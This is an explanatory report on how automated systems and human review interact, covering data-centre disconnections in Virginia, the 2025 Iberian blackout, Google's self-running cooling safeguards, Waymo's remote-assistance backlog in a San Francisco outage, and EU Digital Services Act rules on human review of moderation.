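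At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total drop was about 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. Data centres caused all of it by disconnecting themselves; the utility did not cut them off. For a single data centre, repeated dips are a reasonable warning that a longer outage may be coming. But this scheme counted several effects of one broken part as separate warnings, and many sites made the same error together because they used similar settings.

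The grid recovered easily. Frequency rose to 60.047 cycles per second and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7% above its nominal level, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors, which supply reactive power.

A different setting at the data centres or on the line could have prevented most of the drop. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a data centre set to disconnect at the fifth would have stayed connected. If the line's later reconnection attempts had been more than a minute apart, there would never have been three dips within a minute. The first change would put more strain on a data centre's batteries, and the second would keep a line out of service for longer after some temporary faults. Each existing setting looked reasonable on its own, but nobody had compared the two.

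### The larger repeat in 2026

PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, recorded another loss of about 1,500 megawatts in the same utility's area in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure there disabled another 230,000-volt line, and about 3,800 megawatts of data centre demand disconnected, nearly 4% of PJM's total demand at the time.

This time, the disconnections caused more disconnections. The first data centres to disconnect removed 2,970 megawatts of demand, which raised the voltage and led others to disconnect another 1,099 megawatts. (These figures are preliminary and add up to slightly more than the total.) PJM reduced generation and was back within its limits for imbalance in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that NERC's standards allow.

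An official at PJM said that data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Disconnecting early does the owner little harm, because backup power keeps the servers running, but it puts everyone else who uses the grid at risk. Platforms that send police too many weak reports have a similar incentive.

### How the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. The panel published its findings in March 2026.

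In the half-hour before the collapse, the grid went through two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth across it. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range at 12:32 p.m.

The table combines the sequence in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) with further details from POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

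| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output | About 500 MW |
| From 12:32:00 | Smaller plants reduced output or disconnected | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
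| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnected | |

The grid lost its ordinary lines to France only 24 seconds after it lost the transformer. The third group of disconnections may have been larger than the table shows, since Modern Power Systems reports that changes in frequency suggested a loss of more than 1,100 megawatts.

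Each disconnection made the next more likely. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant producing 100 megawatts might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If it halves its output, it absorbs only 10 units, even if the voltage is rising and absorbing more would help lower it. If its protection system disconnects it, it absorbs none. The voltage then rises further at the remaining plants until it reaches their limits too.

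Some of those limits were wrong. The panel found plants whose protection disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules required them to withstand. Others disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could not see or control most of them.

Even plants with correct settings had little margin. Spain allowed its 400,000-volt network to reach 435,000 volts at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435,000 or 440,000 volts, depending on their age. That left a margin of zero or 5,000 volts. Under the usual European ceiling of 420,000 volts, it would have been at least 15,000 volts.

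### Why the emergency defences failed

Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence against grid collapse that disconnected groups of customers when frequency fell too far, so that demand would match the remaining supply. It worked as designed on 28 April, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, not for excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the flow on the lines, which can raise the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes sometimes make overvoltage worse.

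More shunt reactors were available to lower the voltage. These large coils absorb reactive power, and Spanish operators connected them by hand. At 12:32 p.m. about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pushed the voltage down, and they could not reconnect enough in time.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the operators were a gate, because no reactor would connect until a person acted. A gate is useful when the machine's action might be harmful, but this one delayed the action that could have stopped the harm.

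EPRI, a US research institute for the power industry, counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and warned that so many can make it hard for operators to keep track of the system. Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and they have an interest in how blame is divided between generators and the grid operator. But ENTSO-E's panel also found manual switching too slow, so the concern about manual switching does not rest only on a review the companies paid for.

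The panel did not assign legal responsibility. It also found failings at conventional power stations, several of which had not absorbed or supplied as much reactive power as the rules required. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, insisted that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

Some commentators blamed Spain's reliance on renewable energy. The way wind and solar plants controlled voltage did contribute, but Spanish rules set that method. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Using simulations, the panel also found that extra momentum from heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid, contrary to the argument that Spain needed more of these generators.

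### What the panel recommended

Most of the panel's main recommendations would make automatic control faster or give it more room to work:

- Power plants should adjust their reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping it in a fixed ratio to output.
- Grid operators should automate shunt reactors and keep enough reactive capacity in reserve for rapid changes.
- Spain should keep its 400,000-volt network within the European range of 380,000 to 420,000 volts.
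- Grid operators should check that protective settings follow the rules and include suitable delays.
- New rules should require small solar systems to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage.
- Emergency defences should respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency.

The panel also wanted operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. This is an easy way to find bad settings, because a plant that disconnects needlessly in normal conditions will probably do so in an emergency. According to EPRI, overvoltage protection in Spain had frequently disconnected both generators and customers before the blackout, so there were many cases to investigate. A rise in such disconnections is a warning, like a rise in the overturn rate on a moderation platform.

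If the reactors were automated, a shared fault in their controls could switch many of them wrongly at once. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge, points out that existing automatic transformers wait before adjusting voltage, so that they avoid unnecessary operations. Engineers have to choose delays long enough that equipment doesn't react to harmless spikes but short enough that it can stop a real rise.

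The recommendations are voluntary, but Red Eléctrica says that Spain has carried out or is carrying out many of them. Since the blackout, Spain has begun authorising renewable plants to help control voltage, according to EPRG.

### Learned models that advise grid operators

Grid operators describe learned models mainly as advisory tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, covers models that forecast demand and renewable output and could give control-room staff recommendations at critical moments. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

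PJM uses an AI tool to check applications from new power plants, and sees uses for AI in planning maintenance, forecasting and training operators. But "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", its chief strategy officer says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), adding that the operator's discretion matters more than ever.

According to an expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one obstacle to giving these models more control is that many utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Investigators can hardly begin to trace a learned model's mistake without a record of its inputs and outputs.

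A model that only gives advice can still do harm. If it wrongly forecasts calm conditions, planners may schedule too few power stations that can control voltage, and operators may notice too late to start another. The planners approve the schedule, but they are unlikely to catch the error because they rely on the same forecast. Something similar can happen without AI. On the day of the blackout, Spain had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling units than on any other day recorded in 2025, partly because one had become unavailable the night before and nobody had replaced it.

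Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. CybersecAsia objects that Gartner made the forecast in a press release without publishing its full method.

### Google's self-running cooling system

Outside power grids, Google gave a learned model direct control of data centre cooling equipment in 2018. Two years earlier, Google and its AI company DeepMind had built a model that recommended ways to cool the buildings with less energy. Staff found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so the companies built a version that carried them out itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the design.

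Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the best one that met its safety limits. An operator who spent two minutes checking each of the 288 daily decisions would need more than nine hours a day at every site.

Google used several layers of protection instead of approving each action:

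| Safeguard | How it worked | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow limits | Engineers kept the model within a smaller operating range than the equipment could handle | An action within the range could still be a bad one |
| Uncertainty estimates | The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence | The model could be confident and wrong |
| Two separate checks | The cloud system checked each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again against its own | Both sets of limits could contain the same mistake |
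| Fallback | If the system broke a safety limit, it switched smoothly to a neutral state, with ordinary rules as a backup | The ordinary rules had to keep working |
| Operator override | Staff could leave AI control at any time | Someone had to notice the problem |

The local check is the strongest of these safeguards against a bad decision by the model because it doesn't depend on the model's own confidence estimate. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong decision, as the classifier that removed the Al-Shifa video did. The fallback is also better than Cloudflare's in November 2025, when a failed check crashed its traffic software.

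Google kept the limits narrow for safety, accepting smaller energy savings. The system still cut cooling energy by 12% against the historical baseline at launch, and by around 30% after about nine months. Google planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. It called the system safe and dependable but did not publish how often the checks rejected an action or how often staff took over.

There is little later evidence of how widely the self-running version spread. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google deployed DeepMind's cooling networks across its worldwide data centres, beginning in 2016. But staff still carried out the networks' recommendations by hand that year, so these deployments may not all have been self-running.

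This design would be harder to use on a power grid. A data center warms gradually, so a controller that acts every five minutes can usually correct a poor choice, and staff have some time to step in. The Spanish grid collapse took less than 100 seconds from the first rise in voltage to the loss of the last connection. A learned model could perhaps choose settings for the next hour within strict limits, while simple protective devices continued to handle faults.

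### Reviewing settings, limits and simulations

People can't approve a disconnection that has to happen within 50 milliseconds, but they can spend weeks reviewing the setting that triggers it. Simply comparing each plant's voltage limit and delay with the rules would have found many of the faulty settings in Spain. Reviewers also need to know where a device measures voltage, because the voltage there may differ from the voltage where the plant connects to the grid.

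In Virginia, the problem came from many sites disconnecting together, so checking each site separately would not have been enough. Before connecting large customers, engineers can simulate a fault and add up how much demand would disconnect. NERC recommends such studies and wants grid operators to require models of how large customers respond to faults. It also recommends agreeing in advance on how fast these customers may reconnect, since 1,500 megawatts returning at once could cause another disturbance.

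A simulation can leave out whatever its builders don't know about. Spanish operators had little information about rooftop solar systems, and even after the blackout, ENTSO-E's panel could not investigate in depth how those systems had behaved. Comparing simulations with records of small faults would reveal some of these gaps. The panel also recommended that companies practise for emergencies together and be able to supply detailed records within 24 hours.

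Reviewers can't test a learned controller in every possible situation, but they can decide which equipment it may control, how far and how fast it may adjust that equipment, and what takes over if it fails. They can also feed it false sensor readings in a simulation to see whether those limits hold.

Those limits need to cover all copies of the controller together. Suppose the same model runs 200 batteries, each allowed to change its output by 10 megawatts. If a misleading signal causes them all to act at once, their combined output could change by 2,000 megawatts, about as much as the three largest disconnections in Spain combined, without any battery exceeding its limit. A cap on their combined rate of change would prevent this, but it would also slow their response when the grid needed a large change in output quickly.

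Advance review also requires someone with the power to change a bad setting. In January 2025, NERC published its findings on the first Virginia event. Less than six weeks later, data centres disconnected another 1,500 megawatts of load. They were still not subject to NERC's reliability standards during the much larger event in July 2026. Six days before that event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM does not expect rules requiring data centres to stay connected through brief voltage dips until 2027.

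## When human review is the bottleneck: robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

Most of the systems described so far did harm by acting without human review. Waymo's robotaxis did request it during a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, but they sent the company's remote staff so many requests that answers came late. The waiting cars blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance.

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo (2026) told its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that 829 of its driverless cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

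### Why the cars asked for confirmation

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm whether it should cross. The agent gives advice but doesn't steer, and the car waits in place for the answer.

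The driving software uses learned models, but the confirmation step was a protocol Waymo chose "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed the cars. Waymo did not say whether a learned model or a fixed rule triggers each request. The protocol had worked in smaller outages. In Baum and Laux's terms, the protocol made the human agent a gate, so cars stayed stopped when agents were overloaded.

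Some traffic signals were out by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for human review rose well above their usual level. Waymo did not explain the timing, but the sun had just set, which may have made the intersections harder to judge. At about 5:55 p.m. the company stopped offering rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

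### How a backlog forms

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose remote staff can answer 200 requests a minute and normally receive 100. A blackout raises the number to 1,000 a minute, so the backlog grows by 800 a minute. After ten minutes, 8,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 40 minutes for an answer. Even if requests then fell back to 100 a minute, staff would need 80 minutes to clear the backlog.

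| Change made before the blackout | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Backlog after ten minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 40 minutes |
| Twice the staff | 1,000 | 400 | 6,000 | 15 minutes |
| Cars send 60% fewer requests | 400 | 200 | 2,000 | 10 minutes |
| Cars send 85% fewer requests | 150 | 200 | None | Almost none |

Doubling the staff still leaves a 15-minute wait. The company would need five times the staff to keep up, and on an ordinary day those workers would be busy only a tenth of the time.

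In a real fleet, the backlog can't exceed the number of cars, because a car waiting at one signal doesn't send requests from the next. The backlog reaches that limit only when every car has stopped.

According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars nationwide. If each answer took 30 seconds (another invented figure) and all 70 agents handled only San Francisco requests, they could answer 140 requests a minute. The last of 829 simultaneous requests would wait about six minutes. The car could then have to ask again at another dark signal a few streets later, since the cars crossed an average of about eight dark signals each.

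Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars on a normal day because the cars need help at different times. During the blackout, requests for help became correlated, as errors do, because all the cars used the same protocol and met the same problem.

### What the waiting cars blocked

Waymo logged 1,593 stops among the 829 cars in the affected area, an average of about two per car. Each stop lasted at least two minutes and, under the regulator's definition, needed outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both incorrectly describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

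The total is also an imperfect measure of the backlog. Waymo points out that it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but the company did not say how long those cars had been stopped. Even if none had waited longer than two minutes, the stops would add up to 53 hours. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo refused to give the total, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later.

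The city's own evidence is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency. The most serious incidents were these:

| Time of dispatch | What happened |
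|---|---|
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it |
| 5:14 p.m. | A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | A Waymo car blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire near Grant Avenue |

Waymo cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, and one of those vehicles was delayed 41 minutes. The city did not report whether the ambulance's delay harmed the patient. The backlog probably can't explain the car at the substation, which was already in the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged.

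Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly, as he had had to do on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times during another emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo therefore had six months' warning that the hotline could fail in an emergency.

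Stopping the ride service didn't clear the streets quickly. Most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because the cars still had to find somewhere to park or cross more dark signals on the way to a depot. Waymo retrieved cars manually 62 times, using its own roadside staff or tow trucks. It knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city's records show at least four such incidents.

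### Fewer questions in a known blackout

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark signals with fewer requests for remote assistance. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told city supervisors that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now also triggers an internal alert. In December, such an alert might have led Waymo to act well before 5:55 p.m.

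One objection is that this removes human review when driving is hardest. In a blackout, pedestrians cross unlit streets, some drivers ignore the four-way-stop rule, and police officers direct traffic by hand. A shared outage marker also adds a source of correlated error, since one wrong entry could make every car in a district less cautious.

Part of the answer is that software with data on the outage can rely more on its detection of a dark signal. Suppose, again using invented rates, that one signal in 10,000 is normally dark and the software mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one. About half of its dark readings will then be wrong, so it makes sense to refer them to a person. If 90% of the signals in a district are out, only about one dark reading in 90,000 is wrong. But the car must also determine whether the intersection is clear and what an officer's hand signal means,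 and it could still refer those questions to a person.

A stalled car is also a hazard. The confirmation step was meant to prevent bad crossings, but on 20 December it contributed to congestion while ambulances and fire engines were trying to get through. Waymo told supervisors that its cars had crossed the 7,000 signals without incident. This is encouraging, but the company did not separate the crossings an agent had confirmed from those the cars made alone, so we can't tell from the figure how safe the unconfirmed ones were. The case for letting a car proceed through an ordinary dark signal in a known blackout is still strong, because the alternative was a wait of unknown length in the road.

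### Enough reviewers, and somewhere safe to wait

Jain also told supervisors that Waymo analyses demand for remote assistance in detail and can increase the supply to match. That works for a busy Friday night, but a blackout can multiply demand within minutes, faster than a company can bring in trained people. The company therefore needs enough review capacity for the largest number of cars that one event could stop.

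At the hypothetical rate of 140 answers a minute, staff could handle 280 simultaneous requests if the longest acceptable wait were two minutes. To run 829 cars in one district, Waymo would need about three times as many agents or an update so that two-thirds of the cars didn't need to ask, or it could keep fewer cars there. Waymo declined to tell supervisors when it would have more capacity, according to SFCTA, though it said it had improved staffing for major incidents and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

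Answering requests in the order they arrive may not clear a jam. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If an agent confirms that the third car in a line may proceed, that car still can't move while the first is waiting. Staff would need to see the whole jam and start with the car that would free the most others, or with one blocking an ambulance.

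More staff can't help a car that has lost contact with them. The blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. An earthquake could easily cause both a surge in requests and lost connections.

The car therefore has to wait in a state that stays safe even if no answer comes. Cloudflare's traffic software could have kept using an old file, but a car in the middle of an intersection has no harmless fallback. Stopping usually protects the passengers, and one stopped car is only a nuisance, but hundreds can block the routes that fire engines need, much as hundreds of protective devices can endanger a power grid by disconnecting at the same time.

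A better design would have the car wait before it enters the intersection. If no answer came within, say, 30 seconds, it would turn onto a quieter street or pull over. Waymo did tell its fleet to pull over and park once it suspended service, but by then traffic was heavy and some cars had little room to move. The time limit therefore has to be short enough for the car to leave before other vehicles box it in.

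### Rules and later disruptions

The regulator first required answers about the blackout. San Francisco asked the state to go further and make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test those plans in exercises with the city, and disclose where and for how long their cars had stopped. In July 2026 Mayor Daniel Lurie was still asking California for standards covering emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A month later the commission approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026).

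AB 1777, a 2024 state law, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. A company can meet that standard in a blackout only if it staffs the line for a surge in calls. The person who answers also needs to be able to get the car moved, and San Francisco's fire department says remote staff sometimes can't. The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software, which would keep cars away without a phone call. Waymo would not commit to this at the March hearing.

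Later disruptions have not tested the blackout remedy well, because they were caused mainly by crowds or flooding rather than dark traffic signals. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). On 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm, but cars still got stuck on flooded streets, and the company paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

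Five days later, the company withdrew all its San Francisco cars before the next storms arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Taking cars off the road in advance avoids the queue but leaves people without rides. It also depends on a forecast, and there was none for the substation fire.

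## What the law requires of human review

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets a platform's software remove a post or close an account without human review, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on any complaint from the user. The act protects users in the EU wherever the platform is based. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems in critical infrastructure from December 2027.

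### From the first decision to an outside appeal

The DSA refers to "automated means" of moderation, so matching banks and fixed rules count as well as learned models.

| Stage | What the platform must do | Role of human review |
|---|---|---|
| First decision (Article 17) | Give the user reasons and disclose any automation | Optional |
| Complaint to the platform (Article 20) | Consider the complaint free of charge and reverse mistakes | Qualified staff must supervise |
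| Outside dispute (Article 21) | Cooperate in good faith with a certified body | An independent body decides, but cannot bind the platform |

Article 17 requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments to a user or suspends an account. According to the European Commission, the statement must give the law or term of service behind the decision, the facts the platform relied on and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automation to find the content or make the decision. The requirement doesn't cover deceptive commercial material posted in bulk, which includes a lot of spam.

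Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal whose accounts Meta flagged for fraud, reportedly never learned which post was the problem. A notice that vague would appear to fall short of Article 17. If software removed a harmless cartoon because it matched a wrong entry in a matching bank, a proper notice would tell the owner that software had removed it. But the Act does not expressly require the platform to mention the entry, which would be the most useful detail.

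Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, including about a decision to leave up something they reported. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the article's wording, which requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". In the case of the Al-Shifa video, a classifier rejected the appeal without human review. If that happened to an EU user's appeal, the platform would seem to break this rule.

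The meaning of "supervise" is less clear. A reviewer who watches the video and reads the user's explanation certainly meets the requirement. Because the Act sets no minimum review time, a reviewer who approves several of the software's recommendations a minute arguably meets it too, although experiments may show that such quick checks catch few mistakes.

When a complaint succeeds, Article 20 obliges the platform to reverse the decision the user complained about, but does not expressly require it to fix the cause. A platform could therefore comply with Article 20 by restoring 210 copies of a cartoon one at a time while the bank entry kept causing new copies to be removed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have a separate duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks from their moderation systems. The Commission might be able to use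 that duty to demand that a platform fix the cause of an error.

Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, with or without complaining to the platform first. They pay little or nothing, and they can still go to court. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

### What the 43% figure covers

Platforms send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, it listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. About 1.6 billion of the decisions (43%) were fully automated, or nine million a day.

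Most of the statements had nothing to do with social media. Maynard, who examined the data on his blog, reports that Google Shopping submits the large majority of them, almost entirely about product listings. If its share is 70%, the 43% average could mean that 25% of Google Shopping's decisions and 85% of everyone else's were fully automated, or that the figures were 55% and 15%. Measuring automation in decisions about posts and accounts therefore requires looking at each platform separately.

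The database also doesn't show how many automated decisions were wrong. Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. This could expose a model that works well in English and badly in Slovak. It won't reveal errors in Arabic or Amharic, which are not official EU languages, and the platforms do the measuring themselves.

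### Why overturn rates don't measure overall error

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms in the DSA's first two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Outside bodies disagree with platforms more often. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the Centre could see the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions, including 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave a post up.

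People choose which decisions to appeal, so the 30% and 59% figures don't measure how often platforms make the wrong decision. The table compares two invented platforms whose reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong removals | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Successful appeals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Failed appeals | 2,000 | 2,000 |
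| Overturn rate | 50% | 50% |
| Actual error rate | 1% | 10% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but only one in 50 of the people it wrongs appeals, compared with one in five at Platform A. Perhaps B hides its appeal form. In general:

**overturn rate = e × a ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)**

Here *e* is the share of all decisions that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrong decisions that users appeal, and *b* is the share of correct decisions that users appeal. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if *a* equals *b*, which is as unlikely here as it was for YouTube's removals in 2020.

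The EU's own figures allow only a very wide estimate of the error rate. At the 2026 pace, platforms would have made about 15 billion decisions in two years, and the nearly 50 million reversals would be about 0.3% of them. The true error rate would be close to 0.3% if almost every wronged user had appealed, and close to 30% if users had appealed at random. Even these limits are rough, because a platform may reverse a correct decision after a user supplies new information, or uphold a wrong one.

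Cases that reach a dispute body are even less typical. Three civil society groups that track hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the posts the Centre reviewed that platforms had left up, and the Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of those cases. The groups were looking for failures, so a high rate is to be expected. Estimating the overall error rate would require checking a random sample of all decisions, including those nobody appealed.

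### Rulings made without seeing the content

In 7,378 of the Centre's 10,285 decisions (72%), the platform didn't provide the content, so the Centre ruled for the user by default without reviewing it. Counting these cases as overturned decisions would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but that rate would mainly measure how often platforms failed to cooperate.

The problem is worst for account suspensions, the most common kind of dispute. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible cases and obtained the content in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases, about 2%. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

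A default decision doesn't oblige the platform to restore the account, and the Centre often doesn't learn what the platform did afterward. It does get some results. When a Romanian user lost a TikTok account over a post that TikTok considered hateful, the Centre disagreed and recommended restoring the post and removing the strike, and TikTok complied. But the Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, which is far too long for a post about an election the following week.

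The Centre also can't hear disputes over hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. An EU user in Athenia Rodney's position, banned over material that hackers had posted, would be excluded on both grounds and would need to find another body or go to court.

### Enforcement over complaints

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Users couldn't explain their appeals or provide evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to add a text box for explanations to appeals and let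 users attach up to three files. It must also make the form for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20.

The evidence could help a parent who needs to show a doctor's message, or a hacking victim, but none of the reported commitments specifies who will read it. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, quotes Martha Dimitratou, founder of Repro Uncensored, who wants Meta to explain who examines the files and what part automation plays. She also wants clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Article 20 requires only that platforms handle complaints in a "timely" way, but in Brazil Meta told the electoral court that people would review certain campaign restrictions within two hours.

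The Commission told netzpolitik.org, which published Ströbele Romero's article, that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant. The case therefore ended without a ruling on how much human review Article 20 requires. The Commission can open a new case, but it has no current proceedings on Meta's moderation or complaint handling.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is also investigating X under Article 20. Its *Investigation into X* covers, among other questions, whether people can appeal when X refuses to remove a post they reported, and whether X tells them they can. Like the Meta case, the investigation concerns access to the complaint system more than the people who decide the complaints.

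On 3 December 2026, the European Commission came closer to addressing staffing in a case about missed violations. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements that users saw billions of times, and suggests remedies that include adequate training and resources for human reviewers. Meta can still contest the finding, but if the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Regulators may therefore be able to demand more reviewers under the duty to reduce risks, without relying on the complaint rule.

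### Voluntary standards that ask for more

Civil society groups have proposed stricter standards than the DSA, though no platform has to follow them. Under the Santa Clara Principles, relaunched in 2021 after international consultation, companies should use automation to find or remove content, or suspend accounts, only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy, even if people also review the results. The principle sets no maximum error rate, so a platform could claim to meet it with a model that is wrong 2% of the time or 10%.

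In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the EFF, York and McSherry (2026) build on these principles with eight recommendations. They want automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, and they want human moderators to decide appeals promptly. The recommendation on appeals goes further than Article 20, which arguably lets software decide most of a complaint under a person's supervision. They also call for regular audits of automated systems and of any outside company that supplies moderation. The audits of automated systems would pay particular attention to conflict zones and less common languages.

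Two of the recommendations are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation, openly or in effect, and should not dictate platforms' technical choices to favour particular speech. The first matters for human review because a law with a very short deadline for removals may leave platforms no practical way to comply without letting software act alone.

### Cost, scale and delay

Platforms object that they make too many decisions for people to check. This is a strong argument against reviewing every decision, but a much weaker one against reviewing complaints. If a reviewer can handle 200 cases a day and works 220 days a year, reviewing every decision in the EU database would take about 175,000 people. Reviewing the 165 million appeals from the DSA's first two years would have taken about 1,900 people across all platforms.

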